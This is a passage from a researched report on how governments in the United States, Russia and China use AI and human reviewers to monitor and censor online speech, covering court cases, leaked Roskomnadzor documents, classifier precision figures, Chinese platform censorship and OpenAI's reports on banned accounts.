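Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) proposes that Congress bar federally funded law-enforcement agencies from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' posts. As evidence that monitoring has affected both political camps, it notes that in 2021 the US Postal Service tracked right-leaning accounts that discussed protests against lockdowns. The proposal would end the daily count of negative references if software does the counting. But ICE's experience in 2018 suggests that an agency without machine learning can hire people to do the work. A ban on sentiment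 analysis would still allow searches for keywords or a critic's name.

### What the courts have decided

Courts have ruled against the policy of deporting people for their opinions, but they have not yet ruled on the automated search that may help to find those people.

The leading case is *AAUP v. Rubio*, which the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association filed in March 2025. After a nine-day trial with 15 witnesses, Judge Young held in September that Rubio and the then homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had acted together to chill the speech of non-citizens. He found that the evidence met a higher standard of proof than civil cases usually require. His order of 22 January 2026 declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside.

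Young also ruled that if the government changed the immigration status of one of the associations' non-citizen members, a court would presume that it had done so in retribution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. The appeals court has suspended this part of the order. Both sides have filed their appeal briefs and are waiting for a date for oral argument, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

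A second judge reached a similar result in a case that Stanford University's student newspaper brought. Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, ruled in August 2026 that policies of deporting foreign students over their speech were unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

The case that most directly concerns software is still at an early stage. In October 2025, three unions of car workers, communications workers and teachers sued the State Department and DHS in New York. The unions, represented by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), allege that the government uses AI to search non-citizens' posts for views it dislikes (EFF, *Supplemented Amended Complaint*, 2026). The U.S. Attorney's Office (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case, and in May the two sides were still arguing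 about whether the unions had the right to sue (Law360, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*). If the case goes ahead, the unions could demand documents about the tools, which might finally show how many accounts the software flagged and how often it was wrong.

On 16 November 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union filed *Bluesky Poster 1 v. Pirro*, a class action on behalf of four anonymous users. Prosecutors had issued at least 35 grand jury subpoenas, orders to hand over evidence in a criminal investigation, to identify the people behind accounts that criticised ICE (Robinson 2026, *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*). The plaintiffs say the investigation violates both free speech and the protection against unreasonable searches. The search claim is stronger for the users' identities than it would be for their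 posts, because a person who writes under a pseudonym has not published their name.

*ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) connects the work of the two ICE units with a free speech lawsuit, probably this one. The lawsuit contests the subpoenas, so even a victory might not affect the monitoring contract. Separately, the news site The Intercept (2026) sued DHS in June for records about what it describes as a secret database of protesters.

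### Evidence that people say less

American plaintiffs may have to prove a chilling effect more carefully than European ones. In a 1972 case about Army surveillance of political activists, the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue merely because a monitoring programme's existence makes them afraid to speak. They must show a specific harm or the threat of one. The unions' suit depends partly on this requirement.

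When the unions filed the suit, they reported survey results from their members. Among those who knew of the surveillance, more than 60% in the car workers' union and more than 30% in the communications workers' union had changed what they did on social media. They most often changed what they posted about the Trump administration, according to EFF. Many also took part in fewer rallies or avoided public association with the union, and one person decided not to report a claim of unpaid wages.

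These percentages exclude members who had never heard of the surveillance, so the share of all members who fell silent must be lower. Members who felt strongly were probably also more likely to answer, and they knew that the union opposed the programme. The survey is better evidence that some people changed their behaviour than of how many did.

Court testimony has similar limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the professors, describes non-citizens who withdrew from academic conferences and stayed home from protests. Stanford's student newspaper says in its complaint that students on its staff turned down assignments about the war in Gaza. Young's finding that officials intended to frighten people is well supported, but testimony from 15 witnesses cannot show how many people they frightened.

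Research from outside these disputes offers limited evidence on whether monitoring discourages speech. In 2016 Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communications researcher, showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity. Among those who were reminded and considered such monitoring necessary, people who thought they held a minority opinion were less willing to voice it. Participants only reported what they would do, and they had nothing at stake.

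In a study from the same year, the legal scholar Jon Penney looked at actual behaviour by examining traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views fell by almost 30% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Penney measured reading rather than posting, and a change in the news could account for part of the fall. But these readers risked very little, whereas a student on a visa who posts under their own name could be deported.

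According to YAC News, ICE's privacy assessment states that people who want to avoid collection can restrict who sees their posts or stop posting. The assessment provides for no direct notice to people whose posts ICE collects, so they have no way of knowing whether either step is necessary.

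## Russia: from keyword lists to neural networks

Before ICE asked its contractors to count negative references to the agency, staff at Russia's General Radio Frequency Center had spent years counting negative posts about President Vladimir Putin. The center is a state enterprise within Roskomnadzor, the country's media and internet regulator, and searches the internet on its behalf. Its methods became public through a hack. In November 2022 the Cyberpartisans, a group from Belarus, announced that they had copied more than two terabytes of the center's documents and messages, and journalists published findings from the files in February 2023.

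The centre confirmed the hack but denied that the hackers had reached classified information. Its staff wrote the documents for colleagues and superiors, so the text is franker than anything the operators of KIVI or FARO have published. However, a department that wants a bigger budget may exaggerate in internal papers too. The files end in late 2022, and the evidence for later years comes mostly from officials' statements, tender documents and budgets.

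Meduza's *A ‘Wild Boar’ trained by Yandex* (2023) puts the centre's staff at around 5,000 and its 2022 budget at 20.5 billion roubles, then about $280 million. Both figures also cover its official work, managing radio frequencies. More than 1,000 employees looked for online criticism of Putin, according to *How Roskomnadzor Protects Putin's Power* (2023), an article on the leak by the Russian investigative outlet IStories.

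### Cards and operators

In 2022 the centre still worked mainly with keywords. One program searched a list of news outlets for words connected with subjects such as suicide, extremism and the war in Ukraine, and made a "card" for each suspected violation. An operator read the article and its comments, then accepted or rejected the card. Accepted cards went to the centre's examination department and then to Roskomnadzor, according to IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine*. A second program searched six sites, including YouTube and the Russian network VKontakte. Staff searched Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, TikTok, Telegram and Rutube by hand.

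Each confirmed violation went into a central register, and the author received a letter demanding removal. If the post stayed up, Roskomnadzor blocked the page or the whole website.

One specialist reported at the end of her probation in July 2022 that she drew up at least 100 cards a day. She also entered at least 40 by hand and watched for banned anime films. Even if she did nothing else in an eight-hour day, she would have less than five minutes for each of the 100 cards. At that pace, one operator would need about 109 working days to process the 10,890 flags in the worked example of a million posts.

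The staff could not keep up. When managers asked for creative ideas, an employee replied that the team didn't have so much as a free finger. The monitoring department had to produce eight regular reports in 2019 and twice as many in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, employees worked weekends and holidays to collect criticism of the army, and temporarily stopped compiling reports on terrorism to make time for it.

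The keywords added to the workload. Some, such as "Putler", are almost always insults, but the centre also treated the word "palace" as offensive in posts about Putin. The word refers to corruption allegations, but it would also match a news item about a reception at the Grand Kremlin Palace. The Agency's *The Largest Hack of Russian Censorship* (2023) describes daily tables of between 50 and 1,400 posts about Putin's "critical" health. Some entries had nothing to do with his health, such as reports that he had given awards to doctors. DFRLab's *Data leak suggests crackdown on anti-war social media posts* (2023) found that most comments in one such spreadsheet mentioned "Putin has cancer".

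### A list of 101 topics

IStories published the list of topics that the centre already monitored, mostly by semi-manual methods, and wanted to hand over to new software. These six are on it:

- distribution of child pornography
- promotion of drug use
- suicidal content
- criticism of Russian education
- criticism of Russian healthcare
- criticism of the president's activities

Police in most countries would want to find the material in the first two entries, but no Russian law forbids complaining about a school or a hospital. The list has separate entries for insulting the President and criticizing his activities, so whoever wrote it knew the difference and wanted both. Other topics are neutral, such as discussion of the BRICS group of countries and general mentions of Cossacks, and a few cover specific targets, such as the entire network of supporters of the opposition politician Alexei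 Navalny.

Many entries in the centre's reports make sense only as a survey of public mood. They recorded that people in Chelyabinsk blamed the city authorities for smog, and that others protested against hospital cuts in Shadrinsk and the closure of Murmansk's oceanarium. According to Meduza (2022), regional offices worked from a fixed list of "destabilizing topics" and listed every topic even on days when they found nothing. Spain's FARO also counts lawful opinion alongside possible crimes, but the Russian reports went to the presidential administration and the security services as well as the regulator.

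Even the entries that sound like ordinary crime-fighting could be used against news outlets. In December 2020 Roskomnadzor staff discussed how to block two independent outlets, Proekt and Open Media. A department head suggested that two Proekt articles described methods of suicide. One of them mentioned an interior ministry general who had jumped from a sixth-floor window during an investigation, a fact that the investigators themselves had announced. Roskomnadzor blocked Proekt's site in October 2021 on a different ground, after the state declared the outlet "undesirable".

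A classifier for suicide content might well have flagged that article. An authority trying to remove suicide instructions would consider the flag a false positive that wasted an operator's time, but an official looking for a reason to block Proekt would welcome it. Better software cannot correct this kind of error, because the official has already decided on the outcome.

### The planned replacement

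The centre wanted one system to replace most of this manual work. A program would collect text, sound, images and video from social networks, news sites and search results, and pass them to a "unified analysis module", where neural networks would look for banned material and produce forecasts. Most modern classifiers use neural networks, including the German models that Zufall and colleagues trained.

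MIR, the part for text, was supposed to recognise names and places, sort posts by subject and classify the author's tone as positive, neutral or negative. It was also supposed to find reprints of banned articles and copies of blocked sites at new addresses. Suppose a patient writes, "Three hours in a corridor with a broken arm. Thank you, Mr President." The keyword list would not catch this comment. MIR might classify it as criticism of healthcare, but it could also record the sarcastic thanks as a positive opinion of Putin.

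Vepr ("wild boar") was meant to forecast unrest by finding "points of information tension", subjects that could provoke a public reaction, and predicting how they would spread. Its designers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology studied China's censorship before they began. The technical documents cite the reform years of the 1980s as an example of how quickly dormant grievances can grow. They recommend acting against the people who spread information rather than those who read it, and they require developers to agree with the Federal Security Service (FSB) on their model of threats and violators. The centre planned to run many fake accounts to see into closed groups.

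Oculus, the part of the system that handled images, was supposed to check 200,000 pictures a day. Its training categories included drugs, suicide, and depictions of Putin as a crab, a moth or a vampire.

The leak shows that little of this worked. By 2022 the neural networks searched only results from Yandex, Russia's main search engine, and only for drugs, suicide, child pornography and banned organisations. IStories found no sign that the networks could yet recognise calls for protest or insults to the president, although staff were labelling examples to train them. The centre also struggled to hire. One employee wrote that neural-network experts would turn it down because it had no money to offer and Roskomnadzor had a bad reputation among IT people. A colleague suggested offering them contacts in government and "our friendship".

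The current state of these systems is less clear. In February 2023 Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) cited an official who said that Oculus was working at full scale, though staff had still been labelling its training data five or six months earlier. Planned launch dates for Vepr range from July 2023 to the end of 2024, and Russian press reports now describe it as in use. Nobody outside the government has shown that Vepr can predict a protest. An anonymous machine-learning specialist who attended the centre's conferences told IStories that its predictions would probably be less reliable than a coin toss.

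Accounts of the leak also conflict over whether Yandex helped the centre. Meduza reports that the company raised the centre's limit on automated searches to 300,000 a day, and IStories reports that it granted such a request. According to The Bell's *A regulator leak helps us understand how censorship works*, Yandex refused the request and denies doing Roskomnadzor any favours.

### How often the flags were right

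An internal presentation from the centre compares the neural network with the older keyword dictionaries in January 2022. Its "accuracy" figures are actually precision, the share of automatic finds that a person confirmed. The last two columns of the table convert them into the number of flags an operator must read per confirmed violation.

| Subject | Neural network | Keyword dictionary | Flags per confirmed find, network | Flags per confirmed find, dictionary |
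|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotics | 72% | 78% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Suicide | 60% | 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Child pornography | 79% | 34% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| ISIL | 14% | 27% | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Right Sector (a banned Ukrainian nationalist group) | 20% | 30% | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The network did better than the dictionary on two subjects and worse on three. Of every 100 flags for child pornography, an operator would confirm 79 with the network and 34 with the dictionary. For ISIL, the operator would confirm 14 with the network and 27 with the dictionary. Journalists, historians and officials all write about ISIL without supporting it, and the network apparently could not distinguish their writing from propaganda. Drug dealers' advertisements are easier to recognise, perhaps because they repeat the same few phrases.

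The comparison isn't quite fair, because the network searched Yandex results while the dictionaries searched social networks. Banned material may have been more common in one than in the other, so part of each gap may come from the source rather than the software. The centre could have settled this by running both methods on the same posts. The figures also don't show how much each method missed.

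The centre hoped a combination of the two would reach at least 65% by December 2022. At 65%, about one flag in three would still have been wrong. The target was far higher than KIVI's 22 to 25%, but the figures cover different material.

None of the five subjects involves criticism of the government, for which precision would mean something different. The centre classed reports that Russian troops had killed civilians in Ukraine as "fakes", so a flag on a true report of such killings would count as a success if an operator confirmed it. Precision would then measure how well the software predicted the decisions of operators who had orders about what to call false.

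### Several hundred moderators

The specialist who compared Vepr to a coin toss thought the whole plan was feasible but unreasonably expensive, because it would need engineers, managers, teams to collect and label data, and a data centre full of the latest graphics cards. The specialist thought it could not compete with several hundred badly paid moderators and called it "a great excuse to steal from the budget".

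The centre planned to spend 445 million roubles on developing Oculus from 2022 to 2024, about $6 million at the 2022 rate. If a moderator costs 600,000 roubles a year, including taxes, 300 of them would cost 540 million over the same three years, 95 million more than Oculus. But Oculus handles only pictures and video, and its development budget leaves out the operators who would still have to check what it flags. On these assumptions, the specialist is probably right about the complete system, though the margin depends heavily on the wage.

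The number of people needed to check 200,000 images a day also depends on how long each image takes. Vedomosti, which reported Oculus's launch, gave the earlier manual workload as 106 images and 101 videos a day. If that was one employee's load, checking 200,000 images would take nearly 1,900 people. At three seconds per image, the time the developers planned for Oculus, 21 people could do it in an eight-hour shift. An insulting cartoon of Putin takes seconds to recognise, but a manual for making drugs may take minutes.

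At 100 cards a day, 300 moderators would review 30,000, on a Russian internet where VKontakte alone reports 92.5 million monthly users. Those 30,000 posts have to be selected first, so in practice the specialist's cheap alternative is a keyword search with people reviewing the results. The centre already had that system, and more than 1,000 employees were not enough for the topics it had to cover.

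Evgeny Surkov of the IT company Innostage, by contrast, told the Russian press that AI would significantly cut staff and support costs, according to www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor to Start Using AI to Search for Prohibited Information Online* (2024). Other experts in the same report doubted that anyone in Russia except Yandex and VK has the necessary computing capacity. Roskomnadzor has also confirmed experiments with large language models, according to the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). Such models would remove much of the labelling work on the specialist's list, but they would still need graphics cards, which Western sanctions make harder for Russia to buy.

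### Faster detection and more blocks

The Bell's *AI-powered internet censorship* summarises tender documents, obtained by the newspaper Kommersant in April 2024, that set targets for the new tools. Roskomnadzor's system took an average of three hours to find illegal material in 2023. The regulator wanted to cut this to two hours in 2024 and one hour by the end of 2026, and to reduce the error rate from 20% to 10%.

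If "error rate" means the share of flags that are wrong, precision was already 80% in 2023. In the January 2022 figures, the best category reached 79%, so the average across all categories could not have been higher. Either the software had improved a good deal in a year or two, or Roskomnadzor measures errors differently, for instance after operators remove the obvious mistakes.

Andrei Lipov, the head of Roskomnadzor, gave a different figure, saying that AI had cut detection time from 48 hours to six, according to www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic* (2026). If the average was three hours in 2023, six hours would mean detection had slowed. He may have been comparing with a much earlier year, or including video, which takes longer to check. Neither figure includes posts that the system never finds, so the average would fall if the regulator gave up on the hardest material.

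Roskomnadzor blocked 1.289 million pages in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025* (2026).

| Category | Blocked in 2025 | Increase on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 229,300 | 80% |
| LGBTQ+ themes | 170,300 | 269% |
| Child pornography | 155,600 | 131% |
| Tools for bypassing blocks | more than 93,000 | 1,235% |
| Involving minors in illegal activities | 52,200 | 60% |
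| Alcohol sales | more than 18,700 | 190% |

Urvan Parfentiyev of the Safe Internet Center told Vedomosti that blocks rose because the authorities now treat more types of content as illegal, while Natalia Tylevich, who runs a company called Social Laboratory, credited better text analysis and image recognition. The figures suggest that legal changes contributed at least as much as better software. Pages on LGBTQ+ themes and on bypassing blocks account for about 210,000 of the roughly 478,000 additional blocks, and Russia has recently widened its bans on both. The rise in blocked child pornography is easier to attribute to better detection, because such material was already illegal, but it could also reflect a larger supply.

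Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service's *The kremlin Is Intensifying Digital Repression* (2026) goes further, attributing all 1.289 million blocks to Oculus and Vepr and putting their effectiveness at only about 60%. The service is part of a state at war with Russia, and it does not define "effectiveness" or give a source for the number, which could be a garbled version of the 59% increase. Another Ukrainian state body, the Center for Countering Disinformation, used the same Roskomnadzor total and described the rise as almost 60%, according to Ukrinform's *Russia planning to introduce AI-powered internet traffic censorship*.

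If Roskomnadzor met its target and one in ten blocked pages was still a mistake, it would have wrongly blocked about 129,000 pages in 2025. Outsiders would have trouble finding them because the regulator stopped updating a public register of banned sites in March 2024. It stopped because it can now block sites itself instead of instructing telecoms companies to do so.

### The 2.27-billion-rouble traffic filter

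Much of the 2026 coverage of Russian "AI censorship" concerns a system that filters internet traffic, not posts. Roskomnadzor has spent 2.27 billion roubles (about $29 million) on the system, which uses machine learning and has now been built, according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026). It supplements equipment on telecoms companies' networks that inspects passing data and blocks banned addresses. Roskomnadzor has disclosed little except that the system uses a Russian-made model running on the agency's own infrastructure.

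The main purpose seems to be finding VPNs, which encrypt a user's connection and let people reach blocked sites. CyberInsider explains that machine learning can recognise such connections by their timing and pattern, even when the filter cannot read their contents. Leonid Konik, a partner at the market research firm Comnews Research, expected the system also to block by words and phrases and to find people who had quoted banned material. This seems doubtful for most websites, because the text of a page is already encrypted on its way to the user.

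When this system wrongly flags a connection, it cuts it without first creating a card or involving an operator. It could cut off a company's own VPN, which Russian law still allows. When the digital ministry proposed using AI against VPNs in October 2026, experts warned that connections would be blocked by mistake, especially at first.

Roskomnadzor's deputy head, Oleg Terlyakov, has said that the existing equipment restricts 5,500 new addresses and domains a day. That would be about two million a year, far more than the 1.289 million pages, so the two totals must cover different things. Russia's federal budget sets aside a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering over the next three years. This is about 135 times what the centre planned to spend on Oculus, but none of it is for analysing people's posts.

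### From a flag to a police file

For most authors, the consequence was that their post was deleted. According to the internal report that The Agency published, Roskomnadzor counted 169,000 items of "misinformation" and 40,000 calls to protest in the first nine and a half months of the war, and social networks deleted 150,000 posts. Foreign platforms often refused to delete material. More than 28,600 items stayed up on YouTube, and the regulator counted about 52,400 on Telegram.

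Better detection has limited effect on foreign platforms that refuse to remove content. *The Great Russian Firewall* (Domańska and Chawryło, 2025), a study from a Warsaw think tank funded by the Polish state, reports that Russian authorities asked Google to remove 784,000 items in 2024 and that it complied with only a small fraction. The authorities then made YouTube so slow in Russia that its traffic had fallen by 80% by February 2025.

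The centre's staff also shared what they found through an internal messaging app with about 1,000 registered users, including prosecutors, police, the National Guard and the president's office, in chats with titles such as "Protest Moods" and "Extremism". The Bell reports that the centre forwarded all the negative content it found to the security services, while Meduza writes that it forwarded a selection of the war-related content. Meduza's account is more plausible, since each employee covering the war logged 100 to 300 items a day. According to one internal report, Roskomnadzor sent the police material on 182 "opinion leaders" and on various online communities.

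The message from the patient who thanked the president for the hospital corridor would probably have appeared, at most, as a line in a report on regional discontent, but that line could still identify its author. For example, a table on the mobilisation of reservists lists almost 1,700 posts and comments from two days in October 2022, each with the author's username.

The Agency also found dossiers on well-known critics, covering 30 people and 20 news outlets, with their biographies, publications and social media accounts. The centre made 804 recommendations to declare a person or organisation a "foreign agent", a label that the state uses to discredit its critics. The state added Meduza to the official register two days after the centre recommended it. Two journalists and a lawyer with the same label told The Agency that the justice ministry presents these dossiers in court when people appeal.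 A false statement in a dossier could therefore be used as evidence, although the person would at least see it.

The New York Times, which obtained an earlier set of the regulator's files, reported that Roskomnadzor had also identified people behind anonymous anti-government accounts and given the security agencies details of their online activity. Police arrested some of them and others left the country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

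It is unclear how many prosecutions began with the centre's monitoring. Freedom House reports that the human rights group OVD-Info had counted 935 criminal cases by May 2024 under the wartime laws against discrediting the army or spreading false information about it. Even if all of them had started with the centre's 169,000 "misinformation" finds, fewer than 1% of the finds would have led to a criminal case. The count excludes the fines that courts impose for a first offence of discrediting the army. The system can still be harsh when few finds lead to criminal cases, because a few long prison sentences can frighten many people. Domańska and Chawryło list deep self-censorship and mutual distrust among the government's aims, whereas European authorities treat a chilling effect as something to avoid.

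In 2025 Russia also introduced penalties for deliberately searching for extremist material, and the authorities opened the first case in November.

The FSB tried to go further by connecting media monitoring to restricted databases. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes another leak, which concerned PAUK ("spider"), a portal that a company in Kazan worked on. Officers could use it to question a chatbot built on a large language model, and the answers could include a person's full name, date of birth, telephone number and car registration. The test data were nearly 5,000 items from FSB news briefings, more than 550 of them from independent Russian outlets. The company stopped work in the autumn of 2025 without delivering a working system.

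## China: language models that sort posts for censors

The Chinese government leaves most of the search for banned posts to the companies that run the platforms, unlike Russia, where a state centre employs the people who do it. The companies pay for this work themselves and risk penalties for posts they miss. In recent years they have added large language models to a system of keyword lists, older classifiers and thousands of low-paid reviewers.

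Chinese rules also forbid much more speech than European ones. They require companies to remove content that "subverts state power", "harms the national image" or "disrupts social order", according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that advises the Australian government.

Suppose someone comments under a video, "The ministers told the emperor that every harvest was good, and he believed them until the granaries were empty." The author could be a history teacher or someone mocking today's leaders.

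### Regulators, companies and police

Since March 2020, rules from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, have required platforms to police posts that undermine "ethnic unity", among other things (Lopez and Ottinger, *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, 2026). A law that took effect in the summer of 2026 also requires them to delete and report such posts. Regulators can fine a company that leaves banned posts up, suspend its service or revoke its licence. European fines also push platforms towards deleting posts, but EU law gives users a right to appeal. Chinese users have no formal way to appeal, so a company risks very little by deleting a post by mistake.

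The companies run the classifiers and employ the reviewers. The biggest, including Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, also sell their tools to smaller firms with the same legal duties. Ryan and colleagues describe Baidu's product from the company's own account. The software scores each upload and, depending on the score, blocks it, shows it to fewer people or queues it for review. It sorts the queue into high-risk and standard items. Reviewers then judge satire, coded language and other posts that depend on context, and their decisions are used to train the models.

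A classifier might give the comment about the emperor a middling score even though it contains no banned word. Few people would then see it while it waited for a reviewer, and the author would probably never know. Accounts that repeatedly break the rules build up risk scores that lead to harsher penalties. Tencent's tools can also check nicknames, personal signatures and group chats on workplace platforms.

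Party and government offices buy reports on what people are saying. The trade grew out of a scandal in 2007, when parents searching for missing children exposed brick kilns in Shanxi province that held more than 400 people in slave-like conditions. The outrage spread online faster than officials could contain it. Within a year, state media, technology firms and universities were selling "public opinion monitoring", according to China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025). In 2013, local governments made up 57% of the clients, and one state newspaper's website was about to pass 100 million yuan ($16 million) in revenue from the business.

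Unlike deletion, these reports give officials information they can use either to deal with the cause of a complaint or to silence the person who made it. Eefung, a company in Changsha, claims in its marketing that its software makes writing such reports more than ten times as efficient.

### How many people read posts

Nobody has published a national count of Chinese censors. The available figures measure different things:

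| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 3,000 | ByteDance's censors in a single city, as a Chinese outlet reported in 2019 |
| 1.7 million | Job advertisements connected with censorship, 2015 to 2022 |
| About 560,000 | Job advertisements that a trained classifier identified as censorship work |
| More than 3,000 | Recruitment firms that found or supplied censors in 2025 |

ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* gives the first two figures and attributes the second to research for the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom. The third comes from a study with nearly the same title as the fund's report, *A Silent Silencing Industry*. Its researchers labelled some advertisements by hand and trained a neural network to find the rest. It is unclear why the two totals differ by a factor of three, but a looser definition of censorship work could easily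 explain this. Neither total is the number of jobs, because firms with high staff turnover advertise the same job repeatedly.

It is also unclear whether the number of human reviewers is rising or falling. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) describes growing demand for censorship labour as companies try to comply with the law. Ryan and colleagues collected about 100 job advertisements from 2025, which show that companies were still hiring but not whether they employed more reviewers than before. Automation could reduce the work per post without reducing the number of reviewers, because people post more and the state adds topics to censor.

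Most of the advertised jobs paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, about $420 to $840. In the worked example of a million posts, reading the 10,890 flagged ones would take one Chinese reviewer about 180 hours, or roughly a month. At 45 euros an hour, the same work would cost a German authority about 8,100 euros. Reading all million posts would cost a Chinese company about $39,000 to $77,000 in wages. Using software to choose what people read saves the company most of that money, and dropping the human check as well would save only about one month's wage more. This may be one reason why companies have kept human reviewers even as the software has improved.

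Reviewers also improve the software. The advertisements ask them to report posts that the system wrongly flagged or missed, and to pass on new slang. A Chinese system that receives both kinds of correction, which Germany's KIVI does not, should gradually find more of what the state bans.

### The dataset on an open server

In March 2025, China Media Project and the news site TechCrunch described data that seemed to show a language model helping censors sort posts. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found the data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) gives the size of the data as 133,000 items and 300 gigabytes. That averages more than two megabytes per item, far more than the text of an article takes up, so the server probably held other material as well.

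Alex Colville of China Media Project examined a small part of the data. Each item combined an article with the same prompt, which began by describing the model as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model had to assign the article to one of 38 categories and return the answer in a machine-readable format. The articles dated from roughly February to December 2024 and ranged from state media announcements to opinion pieces on personal accounts.

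Many of the categories were harmless, such as culture and sports. The three with the highest priority were military information, "social developments" and "current affairs developments". Social developments covered social problems, disputes over people's livelihoods, and emergencies. In the data, Colville found advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge, and stories about a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses. The prompt listed Taiwan's political situation under current affairs.

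According to TechCrunch, the instructions also covered political satire, and the model was to flag any text that used historical comparisons to make a point about current political figures. That could include the comment about the emperor. A keyword list can catch that comment only by including a word such as "emperor", which would also match history lessons and reviews of costume dramas. A language model can classify the passage by whether it seems to be about the present.

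An instruction to find satire doesn't show that the model could find it. In the German tests, models with plain prompts wrongly flagged many lawful posts as incitement. Satire is probably harder to recognise, because the author means something other than the literal words. Ryan and colleagues found that in 2025 companies still left satire and coded speech to human reviewers. Reviewers also have to keep up with the new allusions Chinese users make to get round the filters.

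Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the dataset and told TechCrunch that it was "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates want to use language models to improve repression. This is plausible, but the prompt described a narrower purpose, filtering information for public opinion monitoring services. The model sorted articles by subject, regardless of whether they were accurate or critical. One item, a friendly bulletin about Indian and Chinese soldiers on their shared border, matched the official line. A flag may therefore have meant that a client would want to see the article, not that anyone should delete it.

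Nobody has established who owned the data. Baidu sells cloud services, so data on a server linked to it may belong to a customer. China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu was the source, and found no official regulation that uses the three priority categories. The model may have been sorting articles for a monitoring service already in operation, or labelling examples to train a smaller and cheaper classifier, which would have learned the language model's mistakes. No public evidence links the dataset to the deletion of any particular post.

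### The accounts that OpenAI banned

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, but some people there reach it through VPNs. Since early 2025 the company has published several reports on accounts it banned. Four of the reports cover users who wanted help monitoring social media or who described such work.

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users, probably working in China, who wrote sales pitches for an "Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool searched posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit for calls to demonstrate over human rights in China. The users claimed to have sent its findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who were watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. One user debugged code for the tool, which mostly relied on a small version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download.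 OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the tool.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes a user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The proposal did not define "high-risk", so an accurate program would have flagged whoever the police had put in that category.

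OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to polish status reports. Most of the reports concerned campaigns to harass and discredit critics. But the user also described using AI for monitoring and profiling, and said that teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. In another report, the user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. OpenAI matched some of the harassment campaigns to real posts online but could not confirm the claim about the Chinese models.

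OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes the most recent case. Users whose vocabulary resembled that of the Chinese police asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would automatically copy "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, analyse videos and send risk warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. The users also wanted risk assessments of how the public might react to protests, petitions, school bullying and traffic enforcement, so they were interested in everyday discontent as well as dissidents.

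OpenAI competes with Chinese developers and presents the reports as part of its case for "democratic AI", so it has reasons to publicise such accounts. However, it says what it could not verify, and it described the 2025 cases as the work of individual users, with no sign that whole institutions had adopted its models. OpenAI's data would not include a police force that runs a Chinese model on its own computers. The reports are therefore good evidence that people connected with the Chinese state want such tools, but weak evidence of how many exist.

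*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) discusses leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that monitors and manipulates social media and is affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### Error rates and minority languages

Ryan and colleagues drew on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, which show what companies sell and whom they hire. They conclude that AI now carries out much of online censorship, but they give no error rates.

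The closest thing to an official tolerance for error is in a 2025 national standard that covers chatbots and other generative AI but not posts. A developer must check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data, and at least 96% must be free of banned content. In a sample of 4,000, up to 160 items may therefore fail. If software does the checking, the pass mark rises to 98%, perhaps because regulators expect software to miss some banned items that a person would notice.

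Detection seems to be weakest in the languages of ethnic minorities. Lopez and Ottinger report that the models they tested would still write hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. This is indirect evidence, because being willing to write hate speech is different from being able to recognise it, but both depend on how well a model handles the language. Companies advertise for reviewers who read Uyghur and Tibetan. Ryan and colleagues report that the state is paying for models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean because commercial developers have little reason to build them.

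German authorities would consider a gap like this a defect, because the software would leave threats online and misjudge harmless posts. A Tibetan who writes in favour of cultural autonomy may be safer because of the gap. Better software would mistakenly delete fewer Tibetan-language posts, but it would also find more posts that the state wants to suppress.

### Harm from errors and harm from accurate enforcement

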